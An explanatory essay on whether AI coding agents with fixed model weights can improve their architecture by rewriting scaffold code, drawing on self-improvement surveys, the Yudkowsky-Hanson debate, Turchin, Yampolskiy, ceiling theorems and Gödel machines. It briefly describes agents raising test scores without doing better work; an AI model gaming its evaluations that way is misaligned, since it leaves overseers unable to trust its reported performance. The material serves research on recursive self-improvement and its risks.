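# Can an AI agent improve its architecture by rewriting its own code?

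## What code and architecture mean in a self-improving agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets the model act. The model takes in text and returns text. The software turns that text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Many agents do programming work, and the software is itself an ordinary program, so such an agent can open its own source files, change them, and run the changed version.

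*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts 108 methods by which coding agents update themselves, of which two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from part of 2026. Of these methods, 94 mainly change the software and stored material around the model, and the other 14 change the model itself.

People disagree about whether an agent that rewrites its own code can improve its overall architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together to do a task, or only individual parts within a fixed arrangement. A fair amount of this disagreement arises because "code" and "architecture" can each mean several things.

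### The parts of an agent

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that training sets. They determine how the model responds to a given text. Most papers call the model "frozen" when its weights stay the same while the rest of the agent changes.

Everything else is the scaffold: the instructions sent to the model with each task, the tools it can use, its stored notes, the tests, and the control logic that connects these parts. Many papers call this the "harness". Some authors use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the program that runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that running agents keep rebuilding the scaffold from the harness, so the two are not separate in practice.

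A scaffold can be tiny. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, and sorted it into seven subsystems: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and ways for users to extend the program. The smallest agent, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It has one loop, one prompt template, one tool (the command line), a list of messages, and limits on cost and on the number of steps. It has no code for coordinating agents. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, runs every model inside mini-SWE-agent when it wants to compare the models themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, is at the other extreme, with 43 tools and the ability to start agents that can start others.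 Mini-SWE-agent's published scores fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though Barbaste and colleagues caution that the developers reported these scores themselves, with different models and at different dates.

Two parts of the scaffold matter most for what follows, and the first is the order of work. Control flow is the set of rules for what happens next, such as when to call the model, retry or stop. The workflow is the sequence of stages that these rules produce. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) contrasts a pipeline that always runs A, then B, then C with a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last one. More freedom does not necessarily improve results. Agentless, a bug-repair system from 2024, used a fixed pipeline that locates the fault, repairs it and validates the repair, and its results were competitive with those of freer agents.

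The other part is the organisation, which exists only where several agents work together. It determines which agents there are, what each is responsible for, who communicates with whom and who sees what. MetaGPT, for instance, splits a software job among agents acting as product manager, architect and engineer. Such agents can all run on the same model weights. An agent becomes the engineer through the instruction and messages it receives, which both come from the scaffold.

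### Three things that share the name "architecture"

In most of machine learning, "architecture" means the design of the neural network, such as the number and type of its layers and how they connect. Attempts to automate that design are older than today's agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces them through neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs and uses their performance on a task to make better proposals. Editing an agent's scaffold does not change the network. An agent could in principle design and train a new network, but the result would be a new model.

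"Architecture" also means the control flow and workflow of a single agent, or the organisation of several agents. Those are the two senses that matter here. In code-level self-improvement, the agent edits its own program while the model's network and weights stay fixed. The dispute is over whether those edits change how the work is arranged or only individual components.

### A formula and a ladder

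Zhou and colleagues write the configuration of an agent as

A = (S, H, θ)

where S stands for assets, H for architecture and θ for the model's parameters, that is, its weights. Assets are what the agent has at its disposal: memory, skills (stored procedures for a kind of task), tools, and context (the instructions and information that accompany a call to the model). Architecture is how the agent puts these to use, and it splits further:

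H = (h, w, g)

Here h is the harness in the narrow sense of the layer that runs the model's commands, handles errors and determines when to stop. The workflow w consists of stages, the dependencies among them, and the instructions for each stage. The multi-agent organisation g consists of the participants, the links between them, their responsibilities, and their rules for interacting and making decisions.

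The three parts of H overlap, so changing any one of them can address the same problem. For example, an agent might keep submitting patches (changes to a program's code) without testing them. A developer could add a check to h that blocks untested submissions, move the testing stage earlier in w, or change g so that a reviewing agent receives the patch with its test results. None of these changes affects the available tools or the weights.

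Ren and colleagues divide the agent differently, into just the weights and the scaffold, and they divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Their scheme has no separate symbol for organisation, which must therefore fall under control logic, along with routing and scheduling. This is harmless for most purposes, but it obscures the distinction in dispute here, because a report that "the scaffold improved" could refer to a better search tool or to a new division of labour.

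Zhou and colleagues warn that the scope of such a change is more informative than its size in lines of code, because a small edit to the rules that govern execution can affect many later decisions. Their example is an agent that checks its assumptions before a resource-intensive rewrite instead of after it. Moving the check adds no capability and only changes which mistakes reach the finished code.

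A second scheme orders the possible changes by level. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANTA*, which presents a system that rearranges a team of agents in the middle of a task, draw a ladder with eight rungs. Topology, on the seventh rung, is the pattern of communication links among agents, such as a chain, a star with a coordinator at the centre, or a fully linked group. Set against the formula, the rungs line up roughly like this:

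| Rung | What changes | Nearest part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Output | The answer to the current task | None; this is ordinary task work |
| L1 Prompt | The instructions to the model | S |
| L2 Trace | The intermediate steps of reasoning | None, unless the agent keeps the new method |
| L3 Skill or tool | Stored procedures and operations | S |
| L4 Memory | What the agent retains from earlier work | S |
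| L5 Agent role | Who is responsible for what | H |
| L6 Topology | Who communicates with whom, and where checks happen | H |
| L7 Weights | The model itself | θ |

Both schemes treat prompts, tools and memory as shallower than roles and links, and weights as the deepest layer. Huang and colleagues also observe that most existing methods adapt a single agent and do not change how several agents work together.

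But the ladder has no rung for the control flow of a single agent, such as its rules for when to retry or give up. In the formula, these rules belong to h, so improving them counts as architectural change. Given the same evidence, a reader who uses the ladder may well credit self-editing agents with less architectural change than a reader who uses the formula. Neither scheme ranks changes by how much good they do, and a deep edit can easily be a bad one.

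### Three edits to one small agent

The difference is easiest to see in an agent about as simple as mini-SWE-agent, which makes one model call in a loop. In outline its program reads:

```
history = [task]
for step in range(50):
    command = model(history)
    if command == "submit":
        break
    history.append(run(command))
```

The model receives the task and the history so far, and returns a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the history. The loop ends when the model returns "submit" or after fifty steps, and the current state of the code counts as the agent's patch.

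Suppose first that the agent rewrites its search tool. The new version builds an index once and looks things up in it, whereas the old one read every file in the project for each search. The rewrite might take three hundred lines of code, and it might help a lot, since a search that used to time out now finishes. But the loop above does not change, because the same model call still leads to the same kind of action and the same stopping rule. In the formula, this is a change to S.

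Now suppose the agent edits the line containing "submit" so that the scaffold makes a second model call, with instructions to review the patch against the task. The loop ends only if the reviewer approves. If the reviewer objects, the scaffold adds its objections to the history and work resumes. This edit takes four or five lines of code. It adds a reviewer that can block submission, adds a stage to the workflow, and changes the stopping rule. All three parts of H have therefore changed, while the tools and weights stay the same.

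The last edit can be even smaller. Suppose the reviewer has so far seen only the patch and the first agent's summary of it, and the self-improving agent now changes the reviewer's call to include the raw test results. This adds one argument to one function and leaves the set of agents and the order of the stages unchanged. But the reviewer no longer depends on the first agent's account of the tests, so it can catch a class of error that it could not catch before. Zhou and colleagues describe how teams fail when this kind of information is not shared. A tester notices that the environment is wrong, but the developer mistakes the failure for a bug in the code. Better instructions to the developer do not help, because the tester has the missing information.

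All three are code edits that the same self-editing agent could make. Only the second and third change the architecture, even though the first changes the most lines.

A mandatory reviewer is clearly part of the architecture, but whether an optional one counts is a judgement call. If the agent had added the reviewer as a tool, a second participant would exist, but the first model wouldn't have to call it. Zhou and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a lesson that an agent stores as a skill, which works only if the agent retrieves and follows it, and a rule in the control code, which applies whenever execution reaches it.

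Permission to edit the whole program does not determine which kind of edit an agent will make. Zhou and colleagues classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent edits its own source code, as an architecture method. They classify methods by their main target, and one that targets architecture can still produce a long series of tool improvements.

### Editing a product and editing the agent

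A coding agent both writes code and consists of code, so improving the code it works on can be confused with improving the agent itself. When it fixes a bug in a web shop, only the web shop improves. Similarly, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, repeatedly revises candidate programs. Zhou and colleagues count this as task solving because it improves the algorithm rather than AlphaEvolve itself.

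For an agent to have improved itself, they ask for four things. The change must land in some part of A. It must come out of the agent's own experience and feedback. The agent must keep the change and actually use it later. And the changed agent must then do better than the old one under comparable conditions. They write the last condition as an average over tasks q:

gain = average of [ s(new agent, q; B) − s(old agent, q; B) ]

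where s is the score on a task and B is a budget that both versions share. The budget matters for the example above. An agent with a reviewer makes more model calls than an agent without one, and it might score higher only because it takes more attempts. A fair test gives the old agent the same number of calls to spend as it likes.

The condition of actual improvement also excludes some experiments. CTIM-Rover, which gave a bug-repair agent a memory of earlier cases, met the other three conditions, but the agent did no better with the memory than without it. Its developers suspect that irrelevant memories distracted the model.

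The evaluator is whatever supplies the score s. It may be a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator defines "better".

### When self-improvement becomes recursive

Self-improvement is recursive when an improvement also makes the system better at producing later improvements. The single test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, similarly define the process as one in which the system modifies itself, keeps the change, and uses the revised version both for its tasks and for further self-modification.

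Many systems split the work between a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which proposes changes to the system. If a separate, unchanging meta agent wrote the small agent's reviewer edit, the small agent now produces better patches, but the meta agent's next proposal will be no better than before, so the self-improvement isn't recursive. If the small agent instead edits its own program, and its reviewer also checks those edits, the improvement helps it make the next one.

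The faster search tool can also pass this test, because an agent that searches code better can search its own code better. A new division of roles can fail it by not contributing to later improvements. Whether a change is recursive is therefore separate from whether it is architectural, though people who argue about one often seem to have the other in mind.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in strictness. *ReSI* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes programs that only modify themselves, programs that improve themselves within a fixed algorithm, and programs that improve recursively, with each version better than the last at optimising later versions. Chen and colleagues define a stricter kind, open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed outside standard remains.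 Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, in which the system improves against a fixed evaluator. An agent that rewrites its own code but is evaluated by a fixed test suite can therefore be recursive under the looser definitions but not the strict one.

The loop can also extend beyond a single program. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads this as a claim about feedback in technological development, in which people, AI systems, automated tests and computing hardware may all take part. On that reading, even AlphaEvolve can close a loop when an algorithm it finds is added to the infrastructure that AI developers use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that weak loops of this sort, with people in them, are arguably running already.

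### The question and three views of it

The question is whether an agent with a fixed model can improve H by editing its own code, or whether in practice its edits improve S and leave H largely as people designed it.

One view is that code changes leave the main limits in place, because the fixed model and the procedure that proposes and tests the edits determine how far the agent can get. A second view is that control flow, workflow and roles are all code, so an agent that can rewrite its program can also rewrite its architecture. A third is that the organisation of several agents has to be improved separately, because improving the individual agents does not by itself improve how they divide the work.

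## The view that code changes leave the main limits in place

An agent that can edit its own program can make it faster or fix some of its faults. According to the first view, these gains eventually stop because the edits do not improve whatever comes up with the edits. The argument is older than language models, and its earliest form concerns a much simpler kind of program.

### A compiler that compiles itself

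A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is a program, a programmer can write one in the language it translates and then run it on its own source code.

Suppose someone has a slow but working copy of such a compiler. Using it to compile its own source code produces a second copy, which does the same job faster. Using the second copy to compile that source produces a third. Because an optimisation must not change what a program does, the first two copies translate the same source identically. The third copy is therefore the same as the second, so the compiler gets no faster after the first round.

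The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example in *Re: AI big wins* (1998), part of a mailing-list argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had objected that an AI would try its easiest and most promising ideas first, so each later improvement would take more searching and work. Yudkowsky agreed that at any one level of intelligence, a spurt of ideas would be followed by a levelling off. He thought the key steps would be changes to the AI's fundamental architecture, and he did not count optimisation among them.

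Ten years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, found a flaw in the example. A compiler with a time limit may stop before it has tried every optimisation it knows. A faster copy gets further in the same time, so it can produce a third copy that is better than the second. He supposed that the optimised compiler does 20% more work in the same time, and that the extra work brings a proportionate gain. The total speed-up then goes from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and approaches 25%:

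0.20 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.20 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

Each round brings a fifth of the gain of the round before. Yudkowsky calls this ratio k, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average. If k stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the total gain is finite however many rounds follow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives similar figures, with a gain of perhaps 20% from the first self-application, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more. Both sets of figures are illustrative, not measured.

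How far the compiler example applies to a self-editing agent depends on the edit. When the small bug-fixing agent rewrites its search tool to return the same results sooner, it does roughly what a compiler does. Adding a mandatory reviewer changes which patches the agent submits, and an optimising compiler isn't allowed to make that kind of change. The example therefore explains why speeding up a fixed design stalls, but it doesn't show whether redesign stalls too.

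### Improvement on top of a protected level

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in a long exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky argued that nearly all improvement on Earth so far had run on top of a "protected level", which the improvement could not rewrite.

Evolution improves living things through mutation, recombination and selection. A species can evolve a better eye, which can make other adaptations worthwhile, but almost nothing a species evolves changes how selection works. The exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sexual recombination, are so rare and had such large effects that biologists divide the history of life by them. Human culture is similar. One discovery makes the next one easier, but the human brain has the same structure as it did in the first farmers. Writing and the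 scientific method did change how people think. But the scientific method would be of little use to a chimpanzee, and Yudkowsky considered the effect of both shallow compared with the brain's own contribution.

Yudkowsky expected an AI that could understand and rewrite its whole design to escape this limit. It still could not change the laws of physics, but those are not part of the process that searches for improvements. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either plateau or accelerate sharply once someone turns it on itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at a human pace. His argument therefore supports those who think that self-rewriting software must plateau, but only where a protected level remains.

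An agent with a fixed model does keep one of the main limits, because the model that proposes the edits is the only part the agent cannot edit. The agent may rewrite its prompts, its tools and its rules for choosing among proposals, but the same weights still generate every new proposal. This is probably the best reason to take the first view seriously.

But the historical analogy supports this view less than it seems to. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution and culture produced results at an accelerating rate while the process underneath stayed almost constant, because each invention opened the way to others. He did not claim that a protected level makes progress level off. Hanson's reply, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, contested this reading of history. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the past, though, a fixed model could support a long series of improving scaffolds before any limit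 appeared.

Being able to edit every part of itself also doesn't guarantee that a program will make progress. Yudkowsky's example was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising designs. People applied it to problems from circuit design to a war game called Traveller, where it became champion without ever having fought a human. Some of its heuristics suggested new heuristics, and others could alter any heuristic, including themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the conceptual work went into finding a notation in which heuristics could usefully modify themselves without always breaking.

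EURISKO still stalled because its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, even though Lenat helped prune its heuristics. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the changes came from either blind variation or simple procedural rules, both of which search a huge space of possible programs slowly. If he was right, EURISKO was limited by the quality of the changes it proposed, and being able to edit the code that produced them did little to raise that limit.

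EURISKO is only one system, and it didn't work independently, since its author kept intervening. One reader also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation of the stall, which led Lenat to Cyc, a project to give a machine its knowledge piece by piece. Today's language models also write far better code than EURISKO's rules could, so its stall is weak evidence of where a program with better proposals would stop.

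### How much each kind of change could yield

"Rewriting its own code" lumps together changes that may have very different effects. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, separates them. He counts about 30 kinds of self-improvement, spread over hardware, learning, code, goals, outside resources and the number of AIs, and he expects diminishing returns from each. For many of them he guesses how many times more powerful the AI could become:

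| Kind of change | What it involves | Turchin's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and debugging | The same program with fewer errors and more speed | 2 times |
| New subprograms | Modules or scripts for new tasks | 10 times |
| Architectural change | New relations between parts, which may themselves stay the same | No figure |
| Rewriting the core | Changing the part that always runs and carries out the AI's main method of thinking | 100 times |
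| More AIs | Helpers, copies, or organisations made of copies | 1,000 times |
| More hardware | More memory and more machines | 1,000 to millions of times |
| Passive learning | Training neural networks, building databases | Millions of times |

Turchin calls these numbers "guestimates" and warns that their combined value, around 10³³, is not a meaningful prediction. Their order is more interesting. He expects the largest gains from learning and hardware, which for a present-day agent would mostly mean retraining the model or running it on more machines. He thinks tuning existing code without radical changes is unlikely to bring exponential returns. Writing new subprograms is useful and fairly safe, but it gives the AI no recursive power.

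He is also cautious about groups of agents, despite the large multiplier. Simple helper agents add some capability but no recursive self-improvement. Copies working in parallel typically bring logarithmic returns, so each doubling of their number adds roughly the same amount. He also considers organizing copies into something like a research institute, but notes that the effectiveness of human institutes grows more slowly than their staff.

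Turchin calls radical changes to an AI's architecture, goals or "master algorithm" revolutions, and writes that revolutions produce most of the gains in capability. This is hard to reconcile with a table in his paper in which learning and hardware come out far ahead. The master algorithm is his term for the main principle by which an AI processes information, and he expects a new one to be the most powerful change of all. In an agent built on a language model, this principle lies mostly in the model, so an agent that edits only its scaffold can change the relations between its parts but not the principle. Turchin wrote before such agents were common, so placing them in his scheme takes some interpretation.

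He also relays Yampolskiy's idea that if a best possible architecture exists, there may be only a finite number of very strong architectural changes, after which AIs would differ only in their resources and knowledge.

Turchin still predicts a very large total gain. In computer chess, the returns from adding processors and from making each processor faster both flatten out, but the two gains multiply when combined. If 30 kinds of change each brought a doubling, and all the doublings multiplied, the total gain would be a factor of 2³⁰, or more than a billion, even without recursion. On the same assumptions, an agent that could make only five kinds of change would gain a factor of 2⁵ = 32. How much code edits matter would then depend on how many independent kinds of change they cover. Apart from the chess example, Turchin has little evidence that the kinds are independent.

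### Limits that would apply to any program

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that nobody had built working software that recursively improves itself, or proven that it was possible. He then collected the arguments against it. Several are correct, but they describe limits far beyond any agent that still fails on ordinary bug reports. Physics limits how much any computer can compute. Some problems have no solution, and others, such as the game of checkers, already have a perfect one that can't be improved.

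A result by Mahoney looks more damaging. He considers a program that writes its successor, which writes its own successor, and so on. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could generate it. The first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program in the chain, because a computer can run the chain forward from the first. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits to the description. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system would gain very little knowledge in practice.

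The chain in this argument receives nothing from outside, but a coding agent receives test results and error messages at every step and may also read documentation. A program with a short description can also be extremely hard to find. For example, the complete play of a perfect chess engine follows from the rules of chess, which fit on a page, but people would still regard such an engine as an enormous advance.

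Testing is a more practical problem. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. A self-editing agent needs less than that, since it only has to run one new version on particular tasks. Yampolskiy accepts that programs written for a specific purpose avoid the theorem, but he points to difficulties that remain. Most changes trade one ability for another, so someone has to decide whether a version that plays better chess and worse poker is an improvement. Nobody knows how a system should test for intelligence above its own level. The structures at the top of the system also have no higher module to evaluate them.

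Even a simple measure can require a lot of testing. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new one. Faults that do no harm at first pass every test, accumulate from version to version, and may eventually break the program or the way it evaluates its successors. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score is exposed to these problems.

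Löb's theorem matters mainly for systems that rely on proof. Roughly, a consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A program that accepted a rewrite only after proving it sound would therefore have difficulty accepting a successor that uses the same reasoning. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, accepts only rewrites that it can prove beneficial. Agents that accept edits based on test scores do not face the problem in this form, but they also have no guarantee that an edit is beneficial.

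Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" fits current agents better. The obstacle is that a system may need more intelligence to understand itself than it has, much as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. A language-model agent can understand its scaffold, which may be a few hundred lines of readable Python, but its model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The agent can therefore redesign the scaffold more easily than the model, although the scaffold contributes less to its intelligence.

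He also attempts a short proof that deliberate recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the program could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption.

The flaw is that "cannot" could mean two things. If it refers to what the program can do with its present code in a fixed time, there is no contradiction. For example, an agent might fail a task because its searches time out, then build an index and succeed at the next attempt. If "cannot" refers to everything the program could do after any series of rewrites, the conclusion is true by definition, but it doesn't rule out anything that anyone would want to call improvement. Still, the set of everything a program could reach by rewriting itself is useful to reason about, and a recent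 paper bases a more careful argument on it.

### A ceiling set by the fixed model

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare a coding agent to a craftsman whose hands (the model's weights) stay the same while the workshop (the scaffold) changes. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but no rearrangement of the workshop makes them more dexterous. Their argument focuses on the reachable set, meaning all the changes that a given model in a given scaffold can find and carry out.

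They begin with an agent that revises a piece of work in rounds. Let V be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η₁, η₂ and so on be amounts by which each round is sure to raise V on average. After any number of rounds T,

V(start) + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ average V after round T ≤ 1

and therefore

η₁ + η₂ + … ≤ 1 − V(start)

An agent that starts with a score of 0.40 out of 1 can gain at most 0.60. At most six rounds can add 0.10 each, and at most sixty can add 0.01 each, so the gains must shrink toward zero.

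The same reasoning applies with a lower ceiling, the quality B of the best result in the agent's reachable set. The gains can add up to no more than B − V(start), so an agent whose reachable set stays fixed must level off at B or below. It can get past B only if its reachable set grows to include a better result.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues represent an agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its model as (W, C), where W is the weights and C is the whole scaffold. In the formula of Zhou and colleagues, W corresponds to θ, and C includes both the assets S and the architecture H. The argument assumes that rewriting C can enlarge the reachable set while W stays the same, and that the agent cannot exceed some best quality, V*(W), with any scaffold the model can build. Given both assumptions, the system may speed up or slow down along the way, but it ends at or below V*(W), which only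 a change to the model can raise.

They illustrate the enlargement with an agent working on a flaky test, one that passes or fails unpredictably. The agent cannot tell whether its patches work, so it writes a small script that isolates the test and keeps it for later rounds. Patches it could not check before are now within its reach, even though the model has not changed.

To distinguish the two ceilings, suppose that the agent starts at 0.40, the best result it can currently reach is 0.70, and V*(W) is 0.85. Each round closes half of the remaining gap to the current ceiling. After the third round, the agent rewrites its scaffold, which raises the current ceiling to 0.80.

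| Round | Present ceiling | Gain | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | – | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.038 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.069 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.766 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.017 | 0.783 |

The agent's gain nearly doubles in round 4, and by round 6 the agent is well above 0.70, the ceiling that the first three rounds alone would suggest. Progress slows again as the agent approaches 0.80. Further rewrites could raise this new ceiling by at most 0.05, because V*(W) is 0.85. Because gains can pick up again after slowing, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn safety auditors not to treat a fixed model as evidence that an agent's abilities are steady.

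The result covers tools and architecture alike, since a faster search tool, an earlier testing stage and a new division of labour among agents are all changes to C. Any of these changes might raise the present ceiling, but none can raise V*(W). Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still believe that agents improve their overall architecture. The theorem only rules out endless improvement while the model stays the same.

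### How much the ceiling settles

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked their algebra with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean cannot check whether their two assumptions are true of real agents, and the researchers say nobody has measured either one. Testing the assumptions would require holding the model fixed while varying its scaffold, which they did not do in their own experiments on repeated revision and on groups of agents.

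The assumption that a ceiling exists is also much weaker than it sounds. If quality cannot exceed 1, then some V*(W) exists for every model, even if it is only 1 itself. The claim matters only if V*(W) is well below 1, or below whatever level people care about, and the theorem gives no way to estimate V*(W) or how fast an agent would approach it. An agent at 0.78 with a V*(W) of 0.85 has little room left to improve, but one at 0.40 with a V*(W) of 0.99 could improve for a long time before the model became the obstacle. By then its developers might well have replaced the model with a new one that has its own ceiling.

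It is also hard to say when the reachable set has grown. Writing a new test looks like ordinary reasoning about the code the agent is working on, but running it can work like acquiring a new tool, because it lets the agent check patches it could not check before. The paper gives no principled way to distinguish the two cases, so two observers could disagree about whether the same agent had enlarged its reachable set or only searched the old one more thoroughly.

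A scaffold that can start a training run is another exception, because it can change the weights of a model that would otherwise stay fixed. SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own training data, works in a similar way, but its performance on earlier tasks falls as the updates accumulate. A scaffold that calls a stronger outside model is a similar exception, since the agent's limits would then depend partly on that other model.

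On any test with a maximum score, gains must eventually shrink, however fast the agent's reachable set grows, so levelling off on such a test is poor evidence that the agent has reached a limit of its own. The scale can also make large improvements look small. Going from 95% to 99% adds four points, but it cuts failures from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Gains can stay above a fixed size for ever only on a measure without a maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second.

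The proof no longer applies to a measure like that, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect a plateau. They argue informally that an agent that optimises against the same tests for long enough will start to fit those tests instead of the task, and that useful edits will become harder to find. The agent may also learn to raise its score without doing better work, though they concede that this corrupts the measurement and does not limit the agent's abilities. These expectations are sensible, and closer to Hanson's point that easy ideas come first than to a theorem.

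Computability theory, the study of which problems a program could solve with unlimited time and memory, gives a different kind of limit. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers an agent with access to a fixed resource, such as a source that answers certain questions. Lu proves that if the agent revises itself by computable steps, it can solve only those yes-or-no problems that some program with access to the same resource could solve. This holds even if the agent also rewrites its evaluator and the part that proposes improvements, because the whole history of revisions is one long computation that a single program with the same access could have carried out from the beginning.

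This result excludes very little. A slow program that tries every possible answer can belong to the same class as a far better one, and Lu says the result puts no ceiling on practical improvement. One of the paper's experiments shows how much performance can vary within a fixed class. A learner had to work out a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and the kind of input it met most often changed halfway through. One version could revise its own procedure for choosing questions. After the change, but before it had learned the whole rule, it could determine the answer with certainty for about 50% of inputs on average, compared with 9% for a version that could not revise its procedure. Self-revision therefore helped, but a simple greedy method did better than both versions and used fewer resources than the self-revising one.

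Lu's other main result concerns knowing when to stop testing. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. One candidate rule gives 1 when exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1. Another copies the third binary digit from the right. Both give 0 for 3, and 1 for 5 and 6, so testing those three numbers cannot tell them apart, but they give different values for 1. Someone who knows enough about the possible rules can choose tests that identify the hidden one. But Lu proves that no general procedure can always find a sufficient set of tests from the candidates' code alone, even when there are only two candidates.

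For an agent that uses a test suite to decide which edits to keep, this limits certainty but need not prevent improvement. In one of Lu's settings, where unusual inputs were rare, a learner that accepted a 2% risk of error could stop asking the teacher in about 91% of trials. A learner that waited for complete certainty and saw inputs in whatever order they arrived could stop in only about 5%.

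## The view that architecture is written in code and can be rewritten with it

The limit set by a fixed model applies to both tools and architecture, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to edit only its tools. According to the second view, nothing else in principle prevents the agent from editing its architecture. In the small bug-fixing agent, the reviewer's role, its access to the test results and its power to block a patch were all defined in code, so an agent that may edit any line of its program may change them.

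*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) argues that searching over Python programs for better agents can reach every possible combination of prompts, tools and workflow. Python, like most programming languages, is Turing complete, so with enough time and memory it can express any computation that a computer can carry out. Narrower searches exclude some agents. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, varies only the text of an agent's prompts, so it will never produce an agent with a different workflow.

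Restricting which parts of a program can be edited can make a target program unreachable. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, studies programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs in pairs, like a knockout tournament, with an AND, an OR or an exclusive OR at each of seven junctions. Every junction starts as AND. Suppose the target program should return "yes" when the first four inputs are all "yes" or the last four are. The final junction then has to be OR. Lu proves that a repair procedure that may edit only the four junctions where the inputs first meet can never build this program, however it searches. Allowing the procedure to edit the final junction makes the program reachable.

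Hu and colleagues distinguish the search space, which determines what a search can represent, from the search algorithm and the evaluation function. The argument from the generality of programs concerns only the search space. It shows that a self-editing agent could write a better architecture if one exists, but not that the agent will find it.

### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

The most complete version of this view predates language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite all of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

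The computer starts with two programs. One works on the machine's task and may be mediocre. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware's behavior, the resources each operation uses, what is known about the environment, and the initial software itself. The axioms also include a utility function u, which assigns a value to the machine's expected future success.

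The proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof about it. It is looking for a proof of one kind of theorem:

u(run the rewrite now) > u(leave the software as it is)

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The design takes possible later improvements into account through the right-hand side of the inequality. If the software is left as it is, the proof searcher keeps running and may find something better later. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative the present searcher could still produce. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The proof also has to cover every later rewrite that the new software would make, which is his answer to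 the worry that each improver needs a further improver above it.

In this design, the machine can rewrite any part of its software, but it has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber did not think this should worry anyone, because where no proof exists, people can't do much either. His examples of provable gains are mostly modest. It may be easy, for instance, to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. He adds that the value of a limited rewrite is often easier to prove than that of a total one. So even a machine that is free to change everything may tend to make local changes, because those are the ones it can prove worthwhile.

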